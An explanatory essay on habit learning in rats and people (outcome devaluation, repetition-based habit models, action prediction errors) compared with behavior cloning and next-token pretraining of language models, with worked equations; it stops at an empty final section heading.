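# Behavior cloning and language-model pretraining as value-free habit learning

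## Habits, values and learning by copying

Psychologists distinguish goal-directed actions, which an animal chooses for their expected outcome, from habits, which a familiar situation triggers whatever the outcome is now worth. The usual demonstration is to train a rat to press a lever for food and then make the food worthless to it. The pressing was goal-directed if the rat stops, and a habit if it continues. The distinction is also relevant to artificial intelligence because language models and many robots first learn by copying recorded human behavior, without reward, and one theory of habits holds that animals acquire them in much the same way, through repetition alone.

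### The rat and the lever

*Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) describes an early version of the experiment by the psychologist Adams. Rats first learned to press a lever for a reward. Adams then paired the reward with lithium chloride, a drug that causes nausea, until the rats developed an aversion to the reward. In the final test, pressing the lever delivered nothing. Rats that had stopped training soon after mastering the task now pressed less, while rats that had trained long past that point kept pressing despite their aversion.

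The result depends on the lever delivering no food during the test. If the sickening food still arrived, the rat could learn from each press that the lever had turned bad, and almost any kind of learner would slow down. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed about as much as healthy controls while the lever delivered nothing, but less than the controls once the pellets came back. The full procedure, which psychologists call outcome devaluation, is to make an outcome worthless after training and then test, without feedback, whether the action continues. Experimenters can devalue a food by pairing it with nausea or by letting the animal eat its fill of it before the test.

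A second test, contingency degradation, leaves the food as good as ever but breaks the link between pressing the lever and getting food. In a typical experiment, as Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre (2013) describe it in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, the reward that the animal used to earn starts to arrive whether or not it presses. An animal that was pressing in order to get food then presses less, while one pressing out of habit carries on. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, define goal-directed behavior by the two tests together. The action has to reflect knowledge of its outcome, which degradation tests, and the animal has to want that outcome at the moment of choice, which devaluation tests.

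The amount of training needed to produce a habit varies widely. Habits form quickly when the reward becomes available only after varying intervals, which weakens the link between any single lever press and any single food pellet. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, each trial began when the lever slid into the cage, and rats that were still sensitive to devaluation after one session lost that sensitivity within six. But in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) review experiments in which animals that could perform two different actions for two different foods stayed sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training.

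Habits are harder to demonstrate in people than in rats. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports five failures to induce habits experimentally, and notes that only one earlier design had induced them in healthy humans by overtraining. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers can also mistake goal-directed actions for habits when the devaluation is weak. Someone who still rather likes the snack has good reason to carry on, so persistence is evidence of habit only if the outcome has really lost its value.

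### Values, stored or worked out

Since the 2000s, researchers have often described these results in the language of reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of how an agent (a rat, a robot, a program) can learn to collect as much reward as possible. Reward is a numerical score for what has just happened. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a rat at the lever might press it with probability 0.9 and wander off with probability 0.1. The value of an action is an estimate of how much future reward it will bring.

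An agent can determine the value of an action in two ways. In model-based reinforcement learning, it works out the value when needed, using an internal model of its surroundings. For example, it might infer that pressing the lever brings a pellet, that the pellet is food, and that food is good right now. In model-free reinforcement learning, the agent keeps a running score for each action, learned from past rewards, and looks it up without working out the consequences again. This stored score is called a cached value.

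In the simplest case the running score changes like this after every attempt:

new value = old value + α × (reward received − old value)

The bracket is the prediction error, the difference between the reward the agent received and the reward it expected, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If a pellet counts as a reward of 1, the value of pressing starts at 0 and α is 0.2, then the value rises to 0.2 after one pellet, 0.36 after two and 0.488 after three, and settles close to 1 after enough pellets. When the reward is several steps ahead, the agent learns before it arrives by using the stored value of the next step as an estimate of all later reward.

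If the pellets then make the rat ill while it is away from the lever, the stored value of pressing stays near 1, because without a press there is no prediction error to change it. A rat that acts on this value will press when it returns to the lever. The value records only how much reward pressing used to bring, not what the reward was, so it can fall only after new presses bring less reward than predicted. A rat that works out consequences would predict that pressing leads to pellets and pellets lead to nausea, so it would leave the lever alone.

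Daw and colleagues based their case for treating habits as model-free reinforcement learning mainly on that match between cached values and habits. They also wanted to explain why habits develop late in training. They proposed that the brain runs both the model-based and model-free methods in parallel, each with its own uncertainty, and that behavior follows the less uncertain estimate. Early in training, the model-based method learns more from each experience because one new fact about the task changes all the values that depend on it, whereas cached values pass that information back one step at a time. With long training this advantage shrinks, and it matters more that each step of looking ahead adds some error, while recalling a cached value adds none. In their simulations, cached values came to control the lever press, which is two steps before the food, while going to the food tray,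 the last step, stayed goal-directed. Rats seem to show the same split, though Daw and colleagues admitted that the evidence on the food tray was less persuasive.

Biological evidence also supported the equation. Dopamine neurons fire in a pattern that closely resembles its prediction error, and they project to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain. When that region is damaged or loses its dopamine, rats still learn the task, but overtraining no longer makes their pressing insensitive to devaluation.

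The idea spread so widely that researchers often use "habitual" and "model-free" interchangeably, as Miller, Ludvig and colleagues observe in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026) still lists model-free learning as a common approximation of habit in addiction research.

An agent that acts on cached values will keep pressing after devaluation, but so might an agent that has none. The second agent might simply tend to repeat what it did before in that situation, without estimating reward at all. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig have built a model of habits on this kind of value-free repetition. The devaluation test cannot distinguish the two agents, but their behavior depends on different parts of their history. A cached value depends on what an action earned and falls as unrewarded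 presses accumulate, whereas a value-free habit depends on how often the agent took the action.

### Learning from recorded actions

Machines can learn to act without any reward. In behavior cloning, engineers collect demonstrations, which are records of the situations someone faced and what they did in each, and train a policy to reproduce the actions. This is supervised learning, with the recorded action treated as the right answer.

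If a self-driving car's training records contain 100 nearly identical approaches to an amber light, and the human driver braked in 80 and drove through in 20, a cloned policy should brake with probability 0.8. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule for the simple case in which every situation can be listed in a table: the probability of an action is the number of times the demonstrator took it in that situation, divided by the number of times the situation came up. The rule does not depend on whether braking was wise or whether driving through once caused a crash. The paper's demonstration data have no reward labels, and its setup allows for a demonstrator who acts badly.

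Real systems have far too many situations for a table, so they use a neural network and adjust it to maximize a score:

sum over all recorded steps of log π(recorded action | situation)

Here π stands for the policy, and the term after "log" is the probability it gives to what the demonstrator did. The probability of the whole record is a long product, and logarithms turn it into a sum, which is easier to handle. For the amber light, if p is the probability of braking, the score is 80 log p + 20 log(1 − p). With natural logarithms, the score is about −69 at p = 0.5, about −93 at p = 0.99, and about −50 at p = 0.8, which is the maximum. Counting and maximizing log-probability give the same answer. Unlike with the table, what the network learns at one amber light also changes what it does at similar ones.

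Next-token pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model, applies the same recipe to text. A token is a word or a piece of one. The model reads part of a document and gives a probability to every token that might come next, and training raises the probability of the token that did come next. Suppose a web page contains the sentence "The Great Wall of China is visible from space." Once the model has read as far as "from", training pushes up "space". The claim is a popular myth, and that makes no difference to the push. The score is

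sum over all positions of log π(next token | text so far)

which is the previous formula with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Wagenmaker and colleagues draw the same connection when they describe training a model to predict the demonstrator's next "action" as the backbone of pretraining for both language models and robot control. An imitation-trained policy, then, is any policy that comes out of behavior cloning or next-token pretraining.

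Copying is usually followed by more training. In reinforcement fine-tuning, a copied policy makes several attempts at a task, such as a language model answering a question or a robot putting a mug on a shelf. A person, a program that checks mathematical answers, or a sensor that detects whether the mug is on the shelf might then score the attempts. Further training makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely, often with a penalty (the KL penalty) for departing from the policy as it was before this stage (the reference policy). Wagenmaker and colleagues credit reinforcement fine-tuning with much of language models' reasoning ability and alignment with human values, and with more precise movement in robots. However, the method depends on what the copied policy already does, because it can only score outputs that the policy produces. They prove that with too few demonstrations there are tasks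 where, at least half the time, the cloned policy gives zero probability to an action it would need to match the demonstrator. Fine-tuning that starts from such a policy cannot be relied on to find that action.

A fine-tuned language model or robot therefore learns first from a long period of copying and later from reward. Rats in the standard experiments receive reward from the start, which is a large part of why it is so hard to tell whether their habits contain stored values. Behavior cloning and pretraining have no reward term in their training formula. Are policies trained by imitation literally value-free habit learners, as the repetition theory defines the term? If so, what should persist when they are then trained with reward and the goal later changes, whether through new rewards, more training or a new instruction?

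## The theory that habits form by repetition alone

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig turned the much older repetition theory into a working model in *Habits without values* (2019). They wanted to show that repetition alone could reproduce the results of the standard experiments. Their model has a habit system, which tracks what the agent does, and a value-based controller, which estimates how much reward each action brings. A rule sets how much each influences the next action.

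### Habit strengths

The habit system stores a number between 0 and 1, the habit strength, for each action in each situation. After every choice it updates the strengths for that situation. Collingwood (2025), in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*, restates the model's equations, and the update amounts to this:

new strength = old strength + α × (action taken − old strength)

"Action taken" is 1 for the action the agent has just performed and 0 for all the others, and α is again a learning rate. The term in brackets is the action prediction error, the difference between the action taken and how strongly the habit system predicted it. The equation has the same form as the one for cached values, with the action in place of the reward.

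Suppose a rat's habit strength for pressing the lever is 0.9 and α is 0.1. If the rat presses, the error is 0.1 and the strength rises to 0.91, whether the press brings a pellet, nothing or an electric shock. If it grooms instead, the error is −0.9 and the strength for pressing falls to 0.81. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* applies a version of the rule to people's choices between two actions. Each choice moves the strength of the chosen action toward 1 and that of the other toward 0.

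Strength grows quickly at first and then levels off. Starting from zero with α at 0.1, it reaches 0.65 after ten repetitions, 0.88 after twenty and 0.96 after thirty. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, which uses the same equation, notes that people's reports of how automatic a new habit feels follow a similar curve.

If the rat presses 80% of the time, the strength stays near 0.8, where the small, frequent gains from pressing balance the larger, rarer losses from not pressing. Habit strength is therefore a running estimate of how often the agent takes an action in a given situation. A cloned policy copies this same frequency from its demonstrator.

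### Values and the balance between the two

The value-based controller learns from reward prediction errors, but it keeps a separate estimate for each kind of reward. It can therefore lower the value of an action that earns pellets as soon as the rat is full or has learned to dislike them, without further lever presses. This lets it pass the devaluation test, unlike a controller that relies on a cached value.

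The model adds the two influences together to get a drive toward each action:

drive = w × β_h × habit strength + (1 − w) × β_g × value

Here β_h and β_g are fixed scaling constants, and w is the weight on habit, between 0 and 1. The softmax function then turns the drives into probabilities, so the action with the largest drive is the most likely to be chosen, but not certain to be.

The weight changes with experience:

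w = 1 / (1 + exp(w_g × g − w_h × h − w_0))

Here g measures how much value varies across the actions the agent actually takes. With two actions, it equals the gap between their values multiplied by the square root of the product of their probabilities. The term h measures how unequal the habit strengths are, and with two actions it equals the gap between the two strengths divided by √2. The remaining symbols are constants. Control shifts toward values when g is large and toward habit when h is large.

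Suppose pressing is worth 0.5 to a rat and doing anything else is worth nothing, and for illustration that w_g and w_h are 5 and w_0 is 0. At the start, the rat presses half the time and its habit strengths are zero, so g is 0.25, h is 0 and the weight on habit is 0.22. Later, it presses 95% of the time, and its habit strengths are 0.95 for pressing and 0.05 for everything else. Now h is 0.64 and the weight on habit is 0.93. Pressing is still worth 0.5, but g has fallen to 0.11 because the rat so rarely does anything else that its choices hardly affect how much reward it gets.

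If the pellets become worthless, both values and g fall to zero, and almost all the drive comes from the habit strengths. If β_h is also 5, the trained rat presses with probability 0.99, while a rat with no habit strengths has no more reason to press than not to. Contingency degradation works similarly. Once pellets arrive whether or not the rat presses, the two values become equal, g shrinks, and only the habit strengths favor one action over the other.

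Cached values explain that second test less well. As Collingwood recounts, the three took up an earlier argument by Dezfouli and Balleine about experiments in which pressing delays the food. An agent with cached values should learn from the delay that pressing has become the worse choice, and stop. Overtrained animals that keep pressing are better described by a mechanism that ignores reward. The argument is less decisive than it looks, since a cached value can also take many trials to change, but the two accounts do make different predictions.

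The model also accounts for the effect of reward schedules. In an extended version, the agent chooses how fast to press. When food becomes available only after varying intervals, pressing faster earns little extra food, so the value-based controller has less influence and habit takes over sooner. *Habits without values* also attributes perseveration, the tendency of people and animals to repeat an earlier choice regardless of the reward it earned, to the same habit system, operating in tasks not designed to study habits.

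### How behavior passes from values to habit

Miller and colleagues illustrate the hand-over from value-based control to habit with a simulated agent that chooses between two actions, A and B. For 1,000 trials, A is rewarded half the time and B never is, and then the reward rates swap. At first the value-based controller learns that A is better, and the agent chooses A more and more. Every choice of A strengthens the habit of choosing A, even when it brings no reward. As the habit grows, the agent gradually gives less weight to values.

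Soon after the swap, the value-based controller assigns a higher value to B. The habit system continues to favor A until much later, once the agent has been choosing B fairly consistently. In between, the weight on values has to recover enough to override the habit.

The simulation uses a 2016 version of the model, in which that recovery occurs when the agent's overall rate of reward diverges from the rate linked to the value-based controller. The 2019 equations use g and h instead. Under those equations, an agent that has chosen A almost exclusively has to try B occasionally before g can rise, so a strong habit delays recovery.

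The swap distinguishes a value-free habit from a cached value. Suppose both use a learning rate of 0.1, and action A starts with a cached value of 0.5 and a habit strength of 0.95. After seven unrewarded choices of A, the cached value falls to 0.24, while the habit strength rises to 0.98. Lack of reward alone therefore cannot weaken this kind of habit; the agent has to repeatedly do something else.

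Behavior that is first driven by values can become habitual because the habit system learns from every action the agent takes, including those the value-based controller chose. If a rat presses a lever a thousand times to get food, each press strengthens the habit of pressing. The resulting habit will usually favor actions that were once good, since the value-based controller kept choosing them, but it contains no information about why they were good or whether they still are. A useless action repeated just as often for some other reason would produce an equally strong habit.

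### An error signal for actions

The theory also fits some facts about the brain. Damage to particular regions can make an animal's behavior more habitual or more goal-directed, so habits and goal-directed behavior depend on separate circuits. But Miller and colleagues reviewed studies of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning and found that both use largely the same circuits, mostly the ones that goal-directed behavior needs. They concluded that model-free learning is another way of estimating value and belongs with goal-directed behavior, and that habits are separate from both kinds of learning.

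If habits form by repetition alone, the brain should contain a teaching signal for actions as well as one for rewards. Bogacz (2020), in *Dopamine role in learning and action inference*, proposed that separate groups of dopamine neurons carry these signals. In his framework, the habit system learns to mimic the choices of the goal-directed system, and its dopamine neurons fire when the animal departs from its habits. The signal should therefore be large for an unexpected action and shrink as the action becomes routine, whether or not the action is rewarded.

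Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Action prediction error*, looked for such a signal in mice. A mouse poked its nose into a central port, heard a cloud of mostly high or mostly low tones, and had to choose the left or right port accordingly to get water. The experimenters focused on the tail of the striatum, a region that receives dopamine but does not appear to receive the usual reward prediction error. When they temporarily silenced it in trained mice, performance dropped. Destroying its dopamine supply before training made mice learn more slowly and reach a lower final level of accuracy, but did not slow their movements, so it is unlikely that the dopamine served only to get them moving.

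In recordings from the ventral striatum, where reward prediction errors are well established, dopamine rose when water arrived and dipped when it did not. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine responded very little to either outcome. It rose when the mouse moved toward the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and rose more for larger turns. It did so even on trials with no sound, and when the mouse was wandering around an open arena with no task. The response became smaller as the mice learned, as an action prediction error should. When the experimenters manipulated the signal directly, they could bias mice toward repeating what they had done before.

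A signal that tracks movement and fades with practice might have other explanations, such as fading novelty, so the manipulation is stronger evidence than the recordings. Collingwood later fitted competing models to the dopamine data and found that action prediction errors fit better than reward prediction errors.

Greenstreet and colleagues also found that action prediction errors alone cannot support reward-guided learning. A mouse that starts by choosing at random will strengthen left and right about equally for every sound, because nothing in the update rule favors the side with the water. Reward learning has to bias the choices first, and the action signal can then consolidate whatever the mouse has begun to do consistently. On this account, the mice in the experiment never learned by repetition alone.

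In the older studies, rats with lesions of the dorsolateral striatum failed to develop habits despite overtraining, and Bogacz's framework also puts the habit system there. Greenstreet and colleagues found their signal in a different region, the tail of the striatum. They have good evidence that a value-free teaching signal exists and affects learning, but weaker evidence that it causes the lever pressing that survives devaluation.

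### Repetition and reward in human choices

In most experiments, people choose the more rewarding option more often, so it is hard to tell whether they later prefer it because of the reward or the repetition. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, separated these effects. In their Reward Pairs task, they varied how often participants chose an option during training independently of its value, then tested preferences without reward. In a second task, they told participants what to choose and gave no reward for any choice. Participants trained for four or five days under time pressure, because short, unhurried training may be one reason habits are so hard to produce in the lab.

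In the test, participants showed stronger habits for options they had chosen more often during training, and the researchers concluded that habits may arise without any external reward. Few, if any, studies have tested the repetition theory in people more directly. The study was a registered report, so the researchers had committed to their hypotheses and analyses in advance.

Whether the habits were free of *value* is less certain. People sometimes come to like an option more because they have chosen it, even if they never saw what it led to. Nebe and colleagues discuss this effect and treat a gradual change in subjective value as one way frequency might produce habits. If so, repetition created the habit by creating a value. The second task does not settle this, because it removed the experimenter's rewards but did not establish how participants felt about following instructions.

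The study also compared its two new tasks with four established ones: two devaluation tasks, a contingency degradation task, and a task that measures reliance on cached values. Habits formed by repetition had little relation to the value-based measures. This result does not clearly support the theory, because Nebe and colleagues found no evidence of overlap between the different approaches, so the experiments may not all measure the same thing. They also found no association with the habits people reported in daily life.

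Collins (2025) reached the repetition theory by a different route in *A habit and working memory model*. She reanalyzed seven datasets, with 594 participants, from a task whose results researchers had usually explained with a mixture of working memory and cached values. Participants see a picture, press one of three keys and learn whether they were right. Some blocks have two pictures to learn, and others have as many as six. Two pictures fit easily into working memory, but six do not, so participants have to rely more on a slower kind of learning.

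Collins looked at the mistakes. Each picture has two wrong keys, and if people rely on cached values, they should be less likely to press a wrong key they have already tried, since every "incorrect" lowers the value of that key. With few pictures, people did avoid their earlier mistakes. With six pictures, they no longer did in four of the five datasets that included sets that large. In two datasets, the late mistakes in large sets even tended to be the ones people had made more often before. Random carelessness could not explain the pattern, because enough carelessness to produce these errors would have made people much less accurate than they were.

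She then tried models in which the slow process strengthens the link between picture and key whether the answer was right or wrong. Combined with a fast, forgetful working memory that uses feedback, this outcome-blind process fitted the data better than cached values in all six datasets with reliable feedback. A similar combination fitted best in the seventh, where 34 people received feedback that was only probably correct. In the best-fitting model for the first six, a shared setting still allowed learning to be faster or slower after errors than after successes. Feedback might therefore affect how quickly the habit grew but not its direction, whereas in the 2019 model it affects neither.

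On its own, the slow process performed at chance in a simulated choice between two options, however rewarding the better one was. But when Collins gave working memory half the control, its good choices were enough to steer the habit toward the better option. Together, the two behaved much like an agent with cached values, which explains how researchers could have attributed the results to cached values for years. The hand-over is the same as in the reversal simulation, with working memory in the role of the value-based controller.

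The finding is strong for this task, but the task differs from experiments that overtrain rats. People learn a new set of pictures in every block, and the experimenters don't devalue any outcome. Collins herself calls the slow process "habit-like". Not all researchers have adopted this account. *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* still models the slow part of the same task as gradual learning from reward.

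More general doubts about cached values do not necessarily support the repetition theory. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) analyzed a large dataset of human reward learning with models that were partly neural networks. Successful models needed a flexible, rich memory of past events, not just a single running score for each option. Miller was a coauthor, as was Daw, who had done much to establish the cached-value account of habits. The result undermines models that update a reward estimate step by step, but a tally of one's own actions also holds far less information than the memory the successful models needed.

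### Failures to train habits into people

If repetition builds habits, more repetition should build stronger ones, at least until they level off. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed tests of that prediction in people. In one, 74 students learned to avoid an unpleasant shock to either wrist by pressing the foot pedal on the same side. One group practiced twice with each signal and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the participants so, and checked whether they still pressed the pedal for that wrist. The group with more practice was no more likely to press it. Of the other four tests, one used a loud noise, one used a task designed to catch slips of action, and two repeated the only earlier experiment that had succeeded.

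How much this counts against the model depends on how fast habits grow, which the theory does not specify. With a learning rate of 0.1, two presses would give a habit strength of 0.19 and 33 presses a strength of 0.97, so the groups should have behaved very differently. With a rate of 0.001, the strengths would be 0.002 and 0.03, a difference too small to notice. A defender of the theory can assume the slower rate, but Collins found an outcome-blind process with visible effects after far fewer repetitions than overtraining involves. The defender would then need to explain why repetition matters so soon in that task and not in the shock task. Perhaps the shock task was too easy, since participants had only three signals to remember and knew exactly which wrist was safe.

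Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used far more training in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. Over three days, participants pressed a key whenever they liked while a shape was on the screen. During training, pressing earned coins with probability 0.6 and not pressing earned nothing. One shape appeared in 24 two-minute blocks and another in only 6. In the test, pressing still earned coins with probability 0.6, but not pressing now earned them with probability 0.9, so it made sense to stop pressing.

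In the first experiment, the 50 participants included in the analysis responded in about 90% of the one-second windows during training. In the test, they responded in 38% of the windows for the heavily trained shape and 36% for the other. The data favored "no difference" over the predicted effect by about seven to one. The corresponding response rates were 62% and 63% in the second experiment, and 40% and 38% in the third. All three experiments were preregistered.

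| Response rate in the test | Heavily trained shape | Less trained shape |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 38% | 36% |
| Experiment 2 | 62% | 63% |
| Experiment 3 | 40% | 38% |

These results rule out some versions of the theory but not others. In the theory, habit strength follows the proportion of times someone responds, which was almost the same for the two shapes. With a learning rate of 0.01, both habits would have reached their ceiling, at about 0.88 and 0.90, so extra training would have added nothing. A slower rate of 0.001 would easily reconcile the theory with the shock experiment, but the strengths would then have been roughly 0.45 and 0.85, and the test should have detected that difference if habits had much influence on behavior.

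People kept pressing quite often when they would have earned more by doing nothing. They differed widely in whether they realized the rules had changed, so this pressing was not necessarily a habit that both shapes shared. A third shape, which had only two training blocks and a test on the first day, provoked more pressing than the heavily trained one, 48% against 38% in the first experiment. If practice builds habits, the heavily trained shape should have provoked more pressing, although the third shape's test was also the first time participants had met such a change.

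None of these failures favors cached values over repetition. Both accounts predict that overtraining makes behavior less flexible, and both have to explain why it often does not in people. The usual explanation is that alert, fully informed people in a laboratory are good at overriding habits, so an experiment can miss a habit that exists. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* summarizes supporting evidence from a 2019 experiment by Hardwick and colleagues, in which habits dominated when people had to act fast and gave way to goal-directed choices when they had time. Nebe and colleagues put the limit at around 600 milliseconds.

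The 2019 model does not model the timing of responses, so it cannot explain that result. Collingwood extended it by letting responses race toward a threshold and allowing the evidence for each to change partway through a trial. When she fitted this version to Hardwick's data, habits learned from action prediction errors matched most participants' behavior better than the reward-based alternatives did. On this analysis, participants had formed habits, but a test with no time limit would have hidden many of them.

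*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* may also offer a way to produce habits in people without rushing them. It describes training through a mobile app, with a short and a long training group. In an exploratory analysis of about 120 participants, those who relied more on cached values in a separate task also differed in how well they adapted when the app's rewards changed. This result also fits poorly with the repetition theory, whereas Nebe and colleagues had found little connection between habits from repetition and that kind of measure.

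## The view that behavior cloning and pretraining are the same kind of learning

Psychologists still dispute whether repetition alone builds habits in rats and people. Machine learning engineers write the learning rule themselves, so they don't have to infer it from behavior. The case for treating behavior cloning and next-token pretraining as habit learning is based on how that rule changes a policy at each training step.

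### The error in copying

For each situation, a neural network gives every possible action a score, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

π(action) = exp(score of action) / sum of exp(score) over all actions

Training raises the logarithm of the recorded action's probability, which is

log π(recorded action) = score of recorded action − log(sum of exp(score) over all actions)

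The gradient measures how much this quantity changes when each score goes up slightly. The first term changes only with the score of the recorded action, and by the same amount. The second term grows with every score, at a rate equal to that action's probability. So for each action,

gradient = recorded − π(action)

where "recorded" is 1 for the action in the record and 0 for all the others. A training step moves each score a little in that direction:

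new score = old score + α × (recorded − π(action))

The bracket is an action prediction error, with the policy's probability in place of the habit strength. It is positive for the recorded action and negative for every other, like the habit system's errors in Bogacz's framework. It contains no reward and nothing that happened after the action. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a cloning student also has no access to its teacher's value estimates.

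Suppose a driving policy starts with no preference at an amber light, α is 0.5, and the first three records show a driver braking, braking again and then driving through.

| Recorded action | Predicted probability of braking | Error for braking | Error for driving through | New probability of braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braked | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0.62 |
| Braked | 0.62 | +0.38 | −0.38 | 0.71 |
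| Drove through | 0.71 | −0.71 | +0.71 | 0.54 |

If the driver brakes in 80% of the records and the policy brakes with probability p, the average error for braking is 0.8 × (1 − p) − 0.2 × p, or 0.8 − p, which is zero only at p = 0.8. So if each situation has its own scores in a table and the learning rate shrinks over time, the policy settles at the recorded frequency in every situation. A habit strength settles around the same number for the same reason.

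Even at this level, the two rules differ in one way. The habit rule adds the error directly to the habit strength, whereas cloning adds it to a score that softmax then converts into a probability. If an action with a habit strength and predicted probability of 0.01 occurs once, and the learning rate is 0.1, its habit strength rises to 0.11 but its probability under the cloned policy rises only to 0.012. So although both rules use the same error and settle at the same point, they can take very different amounts of time to reach it.

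### Sutton's argument that prediction is not a goal

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made a related claim in podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). He said that language models learn from "here's a situation, and here's what a person did", which fairly describes the pairs in the formula above. When Patel suggested that the model's goal is next-token prediction, Sutton replied that this is not a substantive goal, because predicting tokens does not influence them. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward. Sutton argued that there is no right thing for a model trained on text to say, because it has no such standard.

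Sutton shares the habit view's claim that nothing in the training signal indicates whether an action worked. He also concluded that the trained model has no goals and that what it has learned cannot serve as prior knowledge for later learning from experience. Neither conclusion follows from the gradient, because it describes how the scores change, not everything that a large network ends up computing, and because the people who produced the text usually had purposes of their own. Sutton allowed that a model working on mathematics can have the goal of finding a proof. In a later essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel described base models (language models that have had only pretraining) as doing pure imitation and said that reinforcement learning then turns them into agents with goals. Sutton and Patel disagree much more about what one can build on a base model than about how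 it learned.

Sutton would reject the animal side of the comparison, though, because he denies that animals learn by supervised learning at all. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he argued that nobody gives an animal examples of how its muscles should twitch. That is a good objection to the idea that rats or babies receive correct answers from outside. It does not apply to the repetition theory, in which the target is whatever the animal has just done, so every movement is its own example. The dopamine signal that Greenstreet and colleagues found in mice is evidence that at least one brain region learns this way.

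### Copying rewritten as reward learning

In his essay, Patel also describes imitation learning as reinforcement learning with one-token episodes, in which the model earns reward according to how well it predicts the token. This description would refute the argument if it were correct.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) state a related idea exactly in *On the Generalization of SFT*, by rewriting the gradient of supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient, a standard update in reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning applies the pretraining update to a smaller set of example answers. In a policy gradient, the model samples an output, and training changes that output's probability in proportion to its reward. In their version, the reward is 1 if the sampled output matches the recorded text and 0 otherwise, and the update is divided by the probability the model gave that output. *GFT* (2026)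 derives the same equivalence. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) describes it slightly differently, as reinforcement learning on a teacher's outputs in which every token gets a constant credit of 1.

The algebra is right, but this "reward" only marks what the record contains, so a wise action and a disastrous one both get a 1. One could rewrite the rat's habit rule in the same way, with a reward of 1 for whatever the rat did, so the rewriting is no reason to put cloning and habit in different categories. Wu and colleagues present it only as a theoretical lens.

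The formula also shows why copying differs from maximizing reward, even when the reward is for matching the driver. At the amber light, a learner rewarded for each match would learn to always brake, and would match the driver 80% of the time. Braking with probability 0.8 produces a match only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The cloned policy stays at 0.8 because dividing by the model's probability for each recorded action gives extra weight to actions with low probability.

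Wu and colleagues then tried canceling that division. Under their modified rule, the average push on the score for braking becomes 0.6 × p × (1 − p), which is always positive, so the policy would drift toward braking every time. In tests on real language models, the change raised the average accuracy of one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, by 15.7 points across five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 2.1 points for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This contrast doesn't apply to Patel's version, which rewards the quality of the forecast rather than a single matching guess, but a reward for forecasting what someone did still doesn't estimate the results of doing it.

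### Whose actions the learner copies

The rat in the 2019 habit model learns from its own past actions, whereas a policy trained by ordinary behavior cloning learns only from a record of what someone else did, often years earlier.

A habit can be strengthened by the actions it causes. Suppose a cloned policy and a habit system have both learned from a driver who brakes 80% of the time. The cloned policy brakes 80% of the time, and its training is over. The habit system has strengths of 0.8 for braking and 0.2 for not braking, but the model applies a second softmax to them to choose an action. If habit has full control and its scaling constant is 5, the agent brakes 95% of the time. This strengthens the habit further, until the braking rate levels off at about 99%. In pretraining on a fixed collection of text, the model's outputs do not affect the data it learns from.

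The two learners also weight past actions differently. With a learning rate of 0.1, an action the rat took fifty choices ago has about 0.5% of the weight of its latest action, so the habit mostly reflects recent behavior. A cloned policy that matches its whole record gives old and new demonstrations equal weight.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a policy cloned from someone else's behavior can have little error on the recorded situations and still fail when it runs, because its actions determine which situations come next. A cloned driving policy that drifts toward the edge of the road may have no examples to follow there if the human drivers always kept to their lane. *Physical AI* (2026) treats this as a question of which situations the data cover, not as a flaw in supervised learning itself. Rats don't have quite this problem, since their habits form in the situations they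 get into themselves. A cloned policy's bad behavior in an unfamiliar situation is therefore weak evidence about habits of any kind.

Learning also usually stops before the model goes into use. Sutton complained to Sequoia Capital that a language model's weights never change while it talks to people. Khurram Javed, his former student and cofounder, mentioned the autocomplete in the coding tool Cursor as an exception, because the company updates it with batches of user data. Unlike a rat, whose habit grows with each lever press, most language models don't become more inclined to give an answer by repeating it.

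### The missing partner

An animal's habit system works alongside a value-based system from the start and learns useful behavior from that system's choices. Experiments by Greenstreet and colleagues suggest how much the habit system depends on those choices. In their simulations, an agent with both systems learned faster than one with only the value-based system, but the difference appeared only after the agent had begun to choose consistently, when the habit system had useful behavior to copy. Mice showed a similar pattern. Early in training, silencing either of the two main types of neuron in the tail of the striatum, where the action signal arrives, had no significant effect on the animals' choices. The effect began to grow consistently once they were choosing correctly more than 65% of the time.

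A base model has no value-based system alongside its habits, yet it acquires much useful behavior because it copies human demonstrators, who did the evaluating. Miller and colleagues describe a theory by Friston and others in which an agent acquires habits by observing its own goal-directed behavior over time. Behavior cloning fits that description, except that the goal-directed behavior is someone else's.

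When food becomes worthless to a rat, its goal-directed system is still present and can eventually take back control from the habit. A cloned driving policy runs without the driver who produced its training data, so that driver cannot take over. Pretraining copies millions of writers who wanted different things, so no single set of values selected the behavior. If a base model adjusts its behavior to a new goal, it must use something it learned by copying.

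### Tokens that are not actions

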